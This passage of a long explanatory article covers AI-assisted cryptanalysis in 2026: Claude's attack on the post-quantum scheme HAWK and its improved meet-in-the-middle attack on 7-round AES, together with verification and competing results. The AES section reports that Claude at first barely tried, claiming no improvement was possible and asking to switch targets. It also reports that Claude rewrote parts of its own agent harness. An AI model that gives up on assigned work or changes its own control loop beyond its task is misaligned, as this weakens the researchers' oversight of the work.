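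Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken. He thought the attack showed that this specific design was less secure than the team had hoped, not that the underlying mathematics had failed. People could still use HAWK securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. The designers had pushed for the greatest possible efficiency, knowing this was risky, and Ducas said they "went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods."

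That fits the technical facts fairly well. A scheme with bigger keys from the start might have survived the attack, but it might also never have reached the third round.

Saarinen's dated timeline lists 29 July as the day HAWK's designers withdrew it. After the notice, NIST marked HAWK as withdrawn on its page of third-round candidates. Several accounts of the attack still describe the scheme as a candidate. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), a brief from the late morning of 29 July, does so in summarising the first version of The Hacker News's article. Anthropic's announcement was accurate when it came out, but it also still calls HAWK a candidate. The abstract that Straznickas and Weis posted to a public archive of cryptography papers in August calls HAWK "currently a third-round candidate".

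### Seventeen public hours after weeks of private review

HAWK's designers withdrew it seventeen hours after the attack was announced, but they had known of the attack since June. Qtonic Quantum warned its readers not to mistake the seventeen hours for a very fast evaluation. The designers had time to check the attack, work out the drawbacks of the repairs, and decide what to do if they found no error. They may well have decided to withdraw before Weis posted anything, although they have not said so.

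Apon's five hours are a better guide to how quickly an outside expert can check an attack like this, but the conditions were unusually good. Apon had working code and a finished paper that HAWK's designers had already reviewed, and the attack combined known tools that lattice specialists recognise. A model's raw output, without that review or code, would have taken longer to judge. People in the thread were soon discussing how the field should handle more such claims.

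Keeping the attack private for weeks also had a drawback. HAWK spent 76 days in the third round before its withdrawal, and its designers knew about the attack for at least a third of that time. Outside researchers kept studying the scheme during those weeks, presumably without knowing that a better attack existed. If Anthropic had published in June, they might have spent some of their effort on other work.

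On balance, the delay seems reasonable. It allowed for a better-checked paper, fairer credit and a prompt decision from the team. It did little harm because no users depended on HAWK and the delay lasted weeks in a round that NIST expected to take about two years. The same delay would be harder to judge for a widely deployed scheme, because users might need the time to prepare but would meanwhile be relying on something that a few people knew to be weak.

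### The comparison with SIKE

Anthropic compared HAWK with SIKE to show that serious findings have come late in a NIST selection before. SIKE had survived three rounds of scrutiny when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in mid-2022, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026). NIST had moved it forward for further testing only the month before, as reported at the time in the news article *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*. HAWK's collapse came 11 weeks after NIST promoted it.

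The comparison works for the timing, but the attack on SIKE was much more severe. Castryck and Decru recovered keys for a version of SIKE that its designers had proposed for use, in about an hour on one processor core. Anthropic's program needs around 355 core-hours for a version of HAWK that existed only as a practice target, and it still cannot feasibly break the proposed versions. Larger keys would have restored HAWK's security, but no practical increase in size would have made SIKE secure.

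## The AES run: a week of search on a weakened cipher

### A harness that the model could rewrite

The AES agents worked in successive batches, each leaving written reports for the next, whereas the HAWK agents worked at the same time and exchanged messages. A researcher at Anthropic built a harness in which Claude could pose hypotheses and run experiments to test them, then asked Claude to design an attack better than any published one. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough published two days after the announcement, adds that the harness gave Claude papers and code and let long searches continue between human messages. The harness also let Claude change parts of the loop that ran its agents.

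The first runs made no progress because Claude hardly tried. It claimed that nobody could improve on the existing attacks on AES. In one message, it called five and six rounds "just genuinely hard" and told the researcher that a different outcome would need a different target. In another, it reported finding nothing at five, six or seven rounds "because there's nothing easy to find".

This judgement about the odds was fairly reasonable for such a heavily studied cipher. The attack Claude eventually improved had stood since 2013. But the judgement turned out to be wrong for seven-round AES, and Claude had little reason to search while it believed otherwise.

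The researcher gave no technical advice but complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and said they needed a good amount of prompting. In response, Claude rewrote the harness and added instructions to look for genuinely new ideas. Anthropic credits this one message with the change. Agents in the new harness then found some ideas that would help with attacks on six rounds.

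### Five messages in about a week

The researcher then asked "why not do aes-128 r7?", since the goal was to beat existing approaches. That moved the search from six rounds to seven. Over the next three days, Claude wrote several hundred million tokens. Anthropic counts only three substantive human messages in that time, which it published with their typing errors.

The first message came after a few hours, when Claude was still trying simple attacks. The researcher compared Claude to a top researcher and wrote "we want to find new attacks". By the next morning Claude wanted to switch to another cipher. The researcher replied "no we don't want to change the targets" and reminded Claude that the result had to be worth publishing. That night, in a last message that Anthropic describes as encouragement, the researcher repeated that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

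The message about targets had the clearest effect, because it kept the search on AES when the model would otherwise have left it. The effects of the other two are harder to tell, because Anthropic reports what happened before and after each message but doesn't report a run without them.

The central idea, which Claude named the Möbius Bridge, came "three days later". Anthropic doesn't make clear whether it is counting from the request for seven rounds, which would put the idea on about the third day, or from the last message, which would put it on about the fifth. Nasr and Carlini's technical paper on the attack, *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, says only that the model took tens of hours to produce the core idea, which fits either date.

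Claude spent a few more days refining the attack. By then it had written a billion output tokens. That averages about 1,650 tokens a second over seven days, so many agents must have been working at once.

Anthropic gives no calendar dates for these events. The agent that found the bridge began by reading a report dated 9 April 2026, so the idea came on that day or later. It was probably not much later, because the whole search lasted about a week.

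### A session rewritten by the model

Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) recounts the session in which the idea appeared. Despite the title, the text is a version Mythos Preview rewrote to make the session easier to follow, not the raw record. According to the abstract, the rewrite preserves the agent's actions one for one but summarises the programs it ran and the output it saw. The abstract is the only part a human wrote or edited.

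That makes the document good evidence of what the agent tried and in what order, but weaker evidence of how it reasoned at the time. A rewrite made after the outcome was known could easily make the route look more direct than it was. The model did keep several mistakes, including a programming bug and a false alarm, but outsiders cannot compare the rewrite with the original. The document also covers only one session out of many, chosen because it succeeded.

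### The brief: invent a new family of attack

The agent's role in this session was "inventor". Its task was to invent a new family of attack on six-round AES, as different from existing methods as differential cryptanalysis was when it appeared in 1990. A variant of a known method would not count.

To enforce this, the brief ruled out five families of attack as the agent's main approach: following the differences between pairs of messages, looking for correlations between bits, adding up the results of structured sets of messages, building large tables of the cipher's partial behaviour, and solving the cipher as a system of equations. The agent was instead to "invent a game" by looking for something that nobody had yet tracked through the rounds. Any new mathematical object that kept a detectable pattern through at least four rounds would count as a success, even if it led to no attack.

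Anthropic does not say who wrote the brief, but it closely matches the description of what Claude added when it rewrote the harness, so Claude may well have written it for its own agents. An agent in the previous batch found an error in its brief, which listed the complexity of one seven-round attack as 2^69 when the true figure was about 2^120.

The agent had 24 hours, 30 processor cores, the cipher's source code and a program that encrypted or decrypted messages under a secret key. It could use that program to check only 16 guessed keys, so it could not find the key by trial and error and present that as an attack. It also had to compare its result with a table of the best published attacks and name any that were better. These rules address a weakness of automated research, where an agent told to find something new has a strong incentive to overstate its results.

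### What earlier agents had left behind

The agent started by reading a shared folder that held the previous batch's findings and notebooks, seven properties of AES that the batch had proved and tested, and a long critique. The harness had already tried about 200 variants of known attacks on six-round AES, but none improved on published attacks.

In the report of 9 April, an agent acting as critic reviewed the work of twelve others. It concluded that they had not improved on the best published attacks for any number of rounds. It found one modest result worth publishing, a way to extend an existing six-round attack to recover the whole key. Most of the other results were proofs that particular approaches could not work.

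Six of the reports had proved, in different ways, that one family of attacks cannot beat brute force at seven rounds. The critic told the next batch to treat this as settled. Agents running in parallel can easily duplicate each other's work, and having a critic read every report is a sensible way to limit that.

Four earlier inventors had also left notes. Some had found real patterns in three rounds of AES, but none had turned a pattern into an attack on six rounds. The new agent noticed that all four had worked with addition, which for bytes means XOR. AES also uses a form of multiplication, in a number system with 256 elements, one for each possible byte. None of the four had looked for patterns based on this multiplication, so the new agent decided to.

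### Proposals that failed

Before settling on a direction, the agent considered about twenty candidates and rejected nearly all of them on paper. Many turned out to be known methods under another name. For example, it considered tracking the ratio of two values instead of their difference, then recalled that researchers had introduced this in 2002. It also considered tracking both the difference and the product of two values. This worked until the agent realised that the two quantities determine the original values, just as the sum and product of two ordinary numbers do. Tracking them would only have been a more complicated way of following the same pair of messages.

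It chose the cross-ratio, a quantity calculated from four values. The cross-ratio stays the same under any Möbius transformation, which is a map built from adding, multiplying and taking reciprocals. AES's byte-replacement table, called the S-box, has two steps. The first takes the byte's reciprocal, and the second scrambles its bits in a fixed way. Taking a reciprocal is a Möbius transformation, and so is adding a byte of the key. The cross-ratio is therefore unchanged by both the key addition and the reciprocal step, which is the hardest step for most other methods.

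The second step of the S-box does change the cross-ratio. The agent predicted that a pattern in the cross-ratios would last exactly two rounds, and its program confirmed this for all 1,000 random keys it tested.

The agent then measured how much the S-box's second step disrupts the cross-ratio, and found that a single application makes it almost random. A later statistical test seemed to show a strong signal at three or more rounds, but the agent found that it had compared the data with the wrong baseline and that its program used the same number both as an error marker and as a valid result. After it accounted for these mistakes, no signal remained.

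In another line of work, the agent tested whether the 16 bytes of the cipher's state were independent of one another in a certain sense. Surprisingly, they were not independent in 71 of 5,000 trials at three rounds, far more often than chance could explain. The agent found no such dependence in 10,000 trials at four rounds, the target set in the brief.

### From a failed invariant to the bridge

In Anthropic's brief account of the turning point, Claude proposed and rejected several transforms before arriving at the Möbius idea. It checked the idea mathematically and by computation, then wrote a report that later agents used to develop the rest of the attack.

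The failed work on the cross-ratio seems to have helped the agent find the bridge. Through it, the agent had already worked out which parts of the S-box preserve this kind of structure and which part destroys it. A quantity that survives only part of each round is little use for following data through six rounds, but the bridge has to cross only one S-box, near the end of a known attack.

The agent's brief was to find a new family of attack on six rounds without relying on large tables, but the published result improves an existing attack on seven rounds that depends on an enormous table. Anthropic does not explain how a session with a six-round brief contributed to the seven-round project, though the researcher had asked for seven rounds and the agent's table of published attacks included a note that anything faster than 2^99 at seven rounds would be notable. The ban on familiar methods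 may still have helped by pushing the agent towards a part of AES's structure that the earlier batch had neglected.

The bridge also improved the attack in a way that an earlier agent's negative result had not ruled out. That agent had examined all 16 places where a seven-round attack of the same general type could check for a match, and had found that each required the attacker to guess the same number of key bytes. The critic had checked and approved this result. The count may well have been right, but it assumed that the attacker has to guess every key byte that affects the match, and the bridge avoids one of those guesses.

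### The 2013 attack

Claude improved a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker works inwards from both ends of the cipher and looks for a match between the two. This saves time but uses a lot of memory, because the attacker calculates many possible middle values in advance and stores them in a table.

Nasr and Carlini trace the AES method to 2008 work by Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk. If you encrypt 256 messages that differ only in one byte and keep one byte of each result, you get a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 such sequences, but Demirci and Selçuk noticed that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. An attacker who guesses the right parts of the key in the outer rounds will see a sequence from this smaller set in the middle, and a wrong guess will almost always give one outside it.

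A table with 2^200 entries is no use against AES-128, which has only 2^128 keys. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir cut the table to 2^127 entries. They also stored the values without their order, so the attacker no longer had to guess a key byte that affects only the order. This was the first attack on seven-round AES-128 to beat trying every key, with a complexity of 2^116.

Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean improved it again in 2013. Their attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, work equal to 2^99 encryptions, and storage for about 2^90 blocks. According to Nasr and Carlini, nobody had since found a faster attack on seven-round AES-128 with that many chosen plaintexts.

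The 2013 attack still has to guess a key byte on the output side, between the ciphertext and the stored middle. For each combination of its other guesses, it tries all 256 values of this byte and searches the table each time. Ignoring the order does not avoid this guess, because the byte changes the values themselves.

### One search in place of 256

Suppose you have two unlabeled maps of the same towns, and one has been rescaled and shifted by unknown amounts. You could try every scale and position until the towns lined up, but comparing ratios of distances would be quicker, because rescaling and shifting don't change them.

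The Möbius Bridge works in a similar way. The table holds one collection of values, and the attacker's data gives another. If the attacker guesses the other key bytes correctly, the structure of the AES S-box ensures that, after some conversion, one collection is a stretched and shifted copy of the other in AES's byte arithmetic. A single unknown byte determines both the stretch and the shift. Claude found a fingerprint of the collection that is the same for every value of that byte. The attacker can therefore calculate one fingerprint and search the table for it, instead of making the 256 separate attempts that the 2013 attack needed.

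The byte is still part of the key, as the walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out. The attack recovers it only after finding a match, when doing so takes very little computation.

Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir made the same kind of saving in 2010, at the other end of the table. Their fingerprint ignores the order of the values, and Claude's also ignores the stretch and shift. Finding Claude's fingerprint took insight into the S-box, but a specialist would immediately recognise it as the next step in a line of work that began in 2008.

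Repeating the trick would not remove another factor of 256. Nasr and Carlini explain that every other unknown byte in the attack passes through at least one step that mixes four bytes, which destroys the simple relationship. This mixing is also a large part of what protects the full cipher.

### From 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4

The amount of computation the attack needs depends on how many times it runs its main loop and how much work it does each time. Like earlier papers, Nasr and Carlini measure this work in table lookups. Encrypting one block with full AES takes 160 lookups, one for each of 16 bytes in each of ten rounds, so dividing the number of lookups by 160 gives the equivalent number of encryptions.

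| Version of the attack | Times through the loop | Lookups each time | Total, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge, calculated directly | 2^88 | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| Bridge, with a faster way to calculate the fingerprint | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Bridge, with all the optimisations | 2^88 | 388 | 2^89.3 |

The 2013 attack runs its loop 2^96 times. Each pass takes 1,280 lookups, equivalent to eight (2^3) encryptions, so the total is 2^99 encryptions. The bridge removes a guess with 256 (2^8) possible values, which cuts the number of passes from 2^96 to 2^88.

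The second row shows that the central idea alone makes the new attack slightly slower than the old one, because calculating the fingerprint in the obvious way takes so long. The speedup therefore depended on the further days of work that followed. Claude found a way to calculate the fingerprint with about 1,690 lookups, close enough to the old 1,280 to keep most of the idea's potential gain. It then reduced the work again by reusing results from one pass through the loop in the next, and by switching to a fingerprint that ignores the same unknown byte but takes less work to calculate.

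Going from 2^99 to 2^91.4 is an improvement by a factor of 2^7.6, or about 200, and going to 2^89.3 is an improvement by a factor of 2^9.7, or slightly over 800. Nasr and Carlini recommend the smaller figure to readers who distrust detailed operation counts, because the later optimisations rely on operations that are only roughly measured in lookups.

The researchers also timed the main parts of both attacks on a real machine. By that measure, the new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. Some of Claude's optimisations also speed up the old attack, and when the researchers added them to it, the advantage fell to about 115 times. That seems the fairest estimate of what the bridge itself contributes. It is less than 256 because the new fingerprint takes more work to calculate than the old one, and because the program they timed left out one of the optimisations.

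None of this reduces the 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which far outnumber the encryptions the attack has to perform. Even with that much data, the attack succeeds only about 63 per cent of the time, like the 2013 attack. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that this version is no improvement if you judge an attack by its largest requirement.

They therefore describe a second version that trades memory for data. The 2013 attack, balanced in this way, needs 2^97 plaintexts, 2^99 work and 2^98 memory. The new one needs a little over 2^96 of each. Its largest requirement is 2^96.3, about six and a half times smaller than 2^99. This improvement is much smaller than 800, but it gives a better idea of how much the result reduces the overall difficulty of attacking seven rounds.

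### Does "fully autonomously" fit?

Anthropic describes Claude's independence in several ways. It writes in its project summary that the harness let Claude "fully autonomously discover the AES attack". Further down, it writes that Claude found the result "almost entirely autonomously". It uses "mostly autonomously" for the HAWK and AES results together. Nasr and Carlini write that a language model found the improvements completely autonomously.

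The strongest of these phrases is defensible for the mathematics. None of the five published messages mentions the S-box, a fingerprint, the 2013 attack or any other technical idea, and most would suit almost any research problem. The researchers were not experts in cryptography and say they spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the attack, so they probably didn't supply its main idea without noticing. If Claude wrote the inventor's brief, it also set up much of the search.

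"Fully" overstates Claude's independence in the project as a whole. Left alone, Claude would probably have stopped at least twice, first when it decided that AES was too hard and later when it wanted to change the cipher. People chose AES, chose seven rounds, and insisted on a publishable result when the model was looking for something easy. An experienced supervisor does much the same for a doctoral student, and few people would call the student's work fully independent, even if every idea in the thesis was the student's own.

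The walkthrough similarly objects that Claude did not decide to study AES or to publish a result, and it calls Claude a tool that the researchers used. That probably understates Claude's role. Claude redesigned the project in response to a one-line complaint and noticed that its own statistical test had the wrong baseline, which tools do not usually do.

"Almost entirely" seems about right for the discovery. The human input was small, but the first runs suggest it was necessary, since Claude had produced no attack without it. Most of that input could have been written in advance, because nobody had to understand the mathematics to tell the model to keep the same target and ignore easy results. A later harness could include those instructions from the start.

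## Checking the AES attack, which cannot be run

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack is too large to run. The largest obstacle is the 2^105 chosen plaintexts it needs, and the computation and storage are also out of reach. Going by the timings Nasr and Carlini published, the computation would take about 2^98 processor cycles, or more than 3,000 years on a billion 3-gigahertz cores. The table of stored fingerprints would fill roughly a quadrillion 20-terabyte hard drives.

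The researchers therefore tested the attack in pieces. For it to work as described, the right key has to produce a match in the table, wrong keys have to produce very few matches, and each step has to take as little computation as the researchers say. The evidence is strongest for the right key producing a match and weakest for the amount of computation.

### Does the right key match?

An algebraic proof in the paper shows that the fingerprint does not depend on the key byte that the attack no longer guesses. Nasr and Carlini call this part relatively straightforward to audit and say they are extremely confident it is correct.

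The AES S-box begins by taking a byte's reciprocal, but zero has no reciprocal, so AES leaves it as zero. This exception spoils the match about half the time. The attack therefore calculates two versions of the fingerprint, one of which will match except in one case out of 256. An attacker can make up for those failures by collecting about 0.4 per cent more data.

The researchers also tested the bridge on real AES while working on the version of the attack that trades memory for data. They generated 300 million cases in which the theory predicts a match, apart from known exceptions. About 1 per cent were exceptions, as predicted, and the two sides matched in all the others. That version uses a simpler fingerprint than the main attack, so the test supports the bridge more than the details built on it.

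### Do wrong keys fail to match?

The main attack searches a table of about 2^89 fingerprints about 2^88 times, and nearly all of those searches use a wrong guess. If the fingerprints of wrong guesses clustered, the attacker would spend most of the time on false matches. Nasr and Carlini expect about one false match per 4,000 searches, which a second check can discard with little extra computation.

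That estimate assumes that fingerprints behave almost like random numbers. To test this, the researchers calculated fingerprints for billions of random collections of bytes and counted how many pairs agreed in the first byte, the first two bytes, and so on. The counts were close to the prediction for about half of the 13 bytes that the table stores, which was as many as the sample could test. The researchers extrapolated to the rest.

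The same kind of test exposed a defect in Claude's first fingerprint. In one of its two versions, the first six bytes almost determine the seventh, so the whole fingerprint carries about 85 bits of information, but the attack needs about 91. The final attack uses a second fingerprint, which showed no such defect.

The researchers used the defective fingerprint to calculate the paper's more cautious estimate of the running time, 2^91.4 encryptions. They also report that switching to the second fingerprint, without any of the later shortcuts, gives 2^91.3, so the cautious estimate still holds.

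In another experiment, the researchers took a real AES key, tried all 4.3 billion values of four of its bytes, and compared each resulting fingerprint with the correct one. Only the right guess matched. They repeated this with the second fingerprint and another real key, and the closest wrong guess differed in 8 of the 13 bytes. In a larger trial, they built 2^36 real table entries, searched them with 2^34 real wrong guesses, and again found no false matches.

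These results make a gross error unlikely. But the larger trial amounts to about 2^70 comparisons between a guess and an entry, and the full attack would make about 2^177, so a rare pattern that mattered only at that scale would not show up in the trial.

### What the Lean proof covers

The Lean theorem in *An improved attack on 7-round AES* is about false matches, although the paper describes it as a check of the bridge's central equation. The theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that the fingerprint of 255 bytes chosen uniformly at random appears in a table of a given size. With a table and a number of searches as large as the attack's, the expected number of false matches is at most 2^-23, or about one in eight million.

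That is far better than one false match in 4,000 searches, because the theorem covers the complete 256-bit fingerprint, while the attack's table stores only the first 104 bits. The theorem also assumes that a wrong key guess produces uniformly random bytes. Earlier papers on this type of attack make the same assumption, but nobody has proved it.

Nasr and Carlini point out both gaps and say that their estimate of false matches depends on the measurements. The theorem does rule out a structural flaw that would make many unrelated collections share a fingerprint, but it does not cover how long the attack takes.

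### Recovering keys on a toy cipher and with inside help

The researchers could run the whole attack on a miniature version of AES. It has seven rounds but uses a two-by-two grid of 6-bit cells, so its key has only 24 bits. They built the complete table, with about 71 billion entries, and recovered all eight keys they tried, then all 50 in a later run.

This test was meant to check whether the parts of the attack work together, and they do. It is not a practical way to break the toy cipher, since trying all 16.8 million keys would take far less work than building the table. False matches occurred in 4.60 per cent of searches, close to the predicted 4.59 per cent. The rate was so high because the program used a compact filter that lets some wrong guesses through.

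The toy cipher also gives some idea of the speed-up. Removing the guess cut the number of searches by a factor of 64, the number of values a 6-bit cell can take, but the program ran only 18 times faster than the 2013 attack with the same shortcuts, mainly because the new fingerprint takes longer to calculate. Both ratios would differ for full-size AES.

The other trial used real seven-round AES-128 with full-size keys, but the program took two shortcuts. It built only the one table entry that should match, while a real attacker would need the whole table. It also used the secret key to set up a suitable pair of messages. A real attacker would need the 2^105 chosen plaintexts to have a good chance of getting such a pair.

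With that help, the program recovered 50 out of 50 keys and confirmed each one by encrypting a message. This is good evidence that a correct match leads to the full key, but the test doesn't measure how often a suitable pair turns up in real data. Nasr and Carlini take that part unchanged from the 2013 attack, so an error there would affect the old attack too.

### Is the speed-up real?

Green found the HAWK result easy to check but had more doubts about the AES attack, which he called a modest constant-factor improvement. Nobody can run the attack, so the speed-up has been worked out only on paper, and Green thought it might disappear once someone had gone through all the details. He added that specialists might see the two results differently.

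The paper's range of 200 to 800 partly answers this objection. Even the lower figure, which leaves out most of the loosely counted shortcuts, puts the attack well ahead. But the range is not a margin of error, because both figures count table lookups and leave out some of the same work.

Part of that work is building the table, which the researchers count separately. Including it lowers the top of the range from about 800 to about 500 and the bottom from about 200 to about 140. Leaving it out is defensible, since an attacker could build the table once and use it against any key, but a full accounting should include it.

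The paper's timings are a better answer to Green because they include the work of making table entries. The researchers timed two operations on real seven-round AES and multiplied each timing by the number of times the attack would perform that operation. A candidate in this table is one combination of guesses for the outer key bytes.

| | New attack | 2013 attack with the new shortcuts | 2013 attack as published |
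|---|---|---|---|
| Making one table entry | 376 cycles | 287 cycles | 11,493 cycles |
| Testing one candidate | 649 cycles | 117,141 cycles | 371,236 cycles |
| Whole attack, calculated | 2^98.0 cycles | 2^104.8 cycles | 2^106.5 cycles |

These totals give the measured speed-ups of about 115 and 360. They seem to contain one slip. The paper describes the 2013 attack as using a table of 2^88 entries, but uses 2^80 in this calculation. The larger number would make the published 2013 attack about 3 per cent slower, so the slip hardly matters.

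The timings still involve a huge extrapolation, because no measurement covered more than 2^26 operations. They also don't seem to include the time needed to search a table spread over a quadrillion drives. Nobody knows how long each search would take, but the 2013 attack would need 256 times as many, so including them would probably make the new attack look better by comparison.

The speed-up therefore seems unlikely to disappear under a full accounting. Its exact size is much less certain, and I would treat 800 only as the most favorable count.

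Green's objection is stronger if "running time" means the time from the start of the attack to the end. If each chosen plaintext counts as one encryption, collecting the data takes 64 times as much work as the whole computation in the 2013 attack, so the new attack would finish less than 2 per cent sooner.

For this reason, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on a site about post-quantum security, prefers the balanced version, which gives an improvement of about six and a half times. That figure depends on an assumption about how often wrong fingerprints match by chance. Nasr and Carlini can avoid the assumption by storing longer fingerprints, which reduces the improvement to about four times. This version needs 480 tables, and the researchers calculated how much computation it would take to build them but did not build them.

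### Who checked the work

Nasr and Carlini, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours on the result over nearly a month, including the time spent writing the paper. In the paper, they say that this new division of labor, in which people mainly verify a model's output, feels uncomfortable.

The researchers designed the tests but had a language model carry them out, so the same mistake could have affected both the attack and the programs that tested it. The key recoveries are fairly safe from this problem, because a recovered key can be checked by using it to decrypt messages. The timings and statistics depend more on the code being correct. Anthropic has published the code for all the experiments, and anyone with a large server can repeat the attack on the toy cipher. Building its table took 77 minutes on 32 cores in the first run.

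Anthropic did not name the academics it consulted, but the AES paper thanks six people for comments on an early draft: Orr Dunkelman, Patrick Derbez, Jérémy Jean, Eyal Ronen, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir. They were well qualified to assess it. All but Ronen helped develop the 2010 or 2013 attack, and Ronen has worked with Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir on other attacks on reduced-round AES.

The acknowledgement does not say what any of them confirmed. Someone can comment on a draft without checking its proofs or operation counts, and none of the six seems to have endorsed the result publicly. They would probably have noticed a serious mistake in the parts taken from their own work, but the acknowledgement is weaker evidence than the HAWK designers' withdrawal of their scheme.

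Two days after the announcement, *An improved attack on 7-round AES* noted that broad independent review had only just begun. No cipher specialist seems to have published a detailed check of the operation count since then.

### More claims than experts can check

Software maintainers already struggle to keep up with the bugs that language models find, and Anthropic predicts that academic cryptographers will soon be in the same position. They would then spend much of their time deciding whether a model's results are correct, new and useful. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have produced their paper about ten times faster if a computer had been able to check the attack without running it. They want cryptographers to formalise standard attack techniques so that computers can do such checks.

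According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, Saarinen argued in the pqc-forum thread about HAWK that AI-assisted cryptanalysis should always come with either a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target.

Papers written by people have a similar problem. In his August talk, Saarinen said that the full versions of some conference papers are 80 pages long, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers are not required to read. He predicted that conferences that already ask for working code will also ask for machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a key contribution.

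A scaled-down test can expose a flaw in a proposed attack, as happened with a claim about HAWK from June. Cong Ling and three colleagues had conjectured a polynomial-time attack based on four assumptions they had not tested. Saarinen used AI models to program much of it in two days and tried it at very small sizes. When he doubled the size from 8 to 16, a quantity that governs the number of attempts rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360. The paper's claim implied roughly eightfold growth. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and Ling acknowledged on the forum that one of the assumptions had failed.

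Trying to formalise a proof can also expose a mistake. In early August, Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices. Saarinen could formalise the algorithm but not the proof that it works, because at least two of the supporting results looked wrong. Three other researchers then showed that the algorithm does not solve the problem.

Without either kind of evidence, a claim can stay unresolved. Saarinen gave the example of a possible attack on Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The attack's inventors had sketched a way to decrypt messages but had not tested it end to end, even on toy-sized versions of the scheme. Saarinen found no convincing evidence that the attack worked against Classic McEliece and no clear evidence that it failed.

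The AES attack comes with a Lean theorem and a demonstration on a toy cipher, either of which would satisfy Saarinen's rule. Neither establishes the speed-up, which is the paper's main claim. A demonstration on a small cipher can show that an attack finds keys, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the attack would need on the full-size cipher. A useful rule would have to take into account which claim the evidence supports.

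Green also noted that a formal proof depends heavily on the wording of its theorem, which often takes an expert to check. A careless reader of the AES theorem, for example, could mistake its tiny probability for the attack's real rate of false matches. A formal proof of the running time would be even harder to interpret, because someone would first have to define what counts as one operation, and the difference between 200 and 800 comes largely from that choice.

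Apon, who had confirmed the HAWK attack within hours, asked for common rules for judging AI-made claims, because human reviewers would otherwise be overwhelmed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that Apon wanted to follow the example of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Such a list could save experts a lot of time by letting them reject bad papers early. It would help less with a paper like the AES one, which passes all the obvious checks and where the remaining doubt is about the size of the gain.

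## Other researchers on the same two targets in the same weeks

Between late June and the end of July 2026, other researchers proposed three key-recovery attacks on HAWK and improved the 2013 attack on seven-round AES, which was also Claude's starting point. One of the HAWK attacks failed and the other two were weaker than Anthropic's, but the AES improvement is harder to rank against Claude's.

### A fast attack with a wrong count

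On 25 June 2026, Ben Nelson, Joshua Limbrey, Cong Ling and Andrew Mendelsohn submitted a paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post papers before peer review. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* described an algorithm that would recover HAWK's private key in polynomial time if four assumptions from number theory held. That would have been much worse for HAWK than Anthropic's attack, which takes exponential time.

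The algorithm keeps rewriting the public key at random, without changing the lattice it describes, until it finds a version that an existing method can solve. Its speed depends on how often such versions turn up, which was the subject of the fourth assumption. The team estimated this by counting certain objects called ideals, but left out the ones that involve fractions. There are a great many of these, so solvable versions are far rarer than the paper assumed.

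Nelson and colleagues had not claimed to have broken HAWK. On 30 June, five days after posting, they added a note conceding that the fourth assumption was insufficient and that the algorithm appears to take more than polynomial time. The other three assumptions had held up in independent experiments. The note credits discussions with Daniel Apon and Markku-Juhani Saarinen, whose small-scale test had exposed the problem.

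The abstract does not mention using AI to find the attack, but AI helped refute it. Saarinen's test took perhaps a few hundred prompts to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) also gives a machine-checked proof that, under explicit assumptions, the running time is more than polynomial. He roughly estimates that the quantity governing the number of attempts grows faster than exponentially. If so, the attack would be slower than the old lattice attack at large sizes.

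### Luo's attack with GPT-5.6

Hengyi Luo's attack is the only one of the four works known to have come from a model. Luo disclosed it in the pqc-forum thread about Anthropic's result. According to the Qtonic Quantum newsletter, GPT-5.6 produced the attack by a different mathematical route, a coding agent implemented it, and the draft was dated 17 July. The result was weaker than Anthropic's, but the newsletter does not give the size of the gap.

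Luo had probably worked on HAWK before. An H. Luo, presumably the same person, is the first author of the 2024 paper that reported a symmetry HAWK's designers had overlooked. If so, the people who ran the two AI-assisted attacks had very different backgrounds, since Anthropic's operator was not a lattice specialist. Nobody has published how long Luo's run took, what it cost or how much Luo contributed, so we can't conclude from its weaker result that GPT-5.6 was the weaker model.

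Qtonic Quantum's newsletter emphasized the dates, writing that two unrelated teams with two different models had attacked the same scheme eleven days apart. That counts from the date on Luo's draft to Anthropic's public post. But Anthropic had shown its attack to HAWK's designers in June, so it had the result at least 17 days before the date on Luo's draft. The newsletter's main point still holds, because Luo could not have relied on a paper that was still private unless someone had leaked it, and nothing suggests that anyone did.

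### A human result two days after the announcement

On 30 July, the day after HAWK's designers withdrew it, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), two mathematicians at the University of Bordeaux, submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* to the archive. They also reduce recovering a HAWK key to solving shortest vector problems in fewer dimensions. Their abstract mentions neither AI nor Anthropic. The paper is probably the work Léo Ducas had in mind when he said that a human had reached similar results later the same week.

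Guilhem Mureau and Alice Pellet-Mary started from a 2025 paper they had written with four others, which Nelson and colleagues had also built on. The paper turned HAWK's lattice problem into a problem about quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Mureau and Pellet-Mary used it to derive a smaller lattice problem that an attacker can solve instead. For HAWK, they also worked out the exact shape of the smaller lattice, which let them adapt the algorithm Ducas published in 2023.

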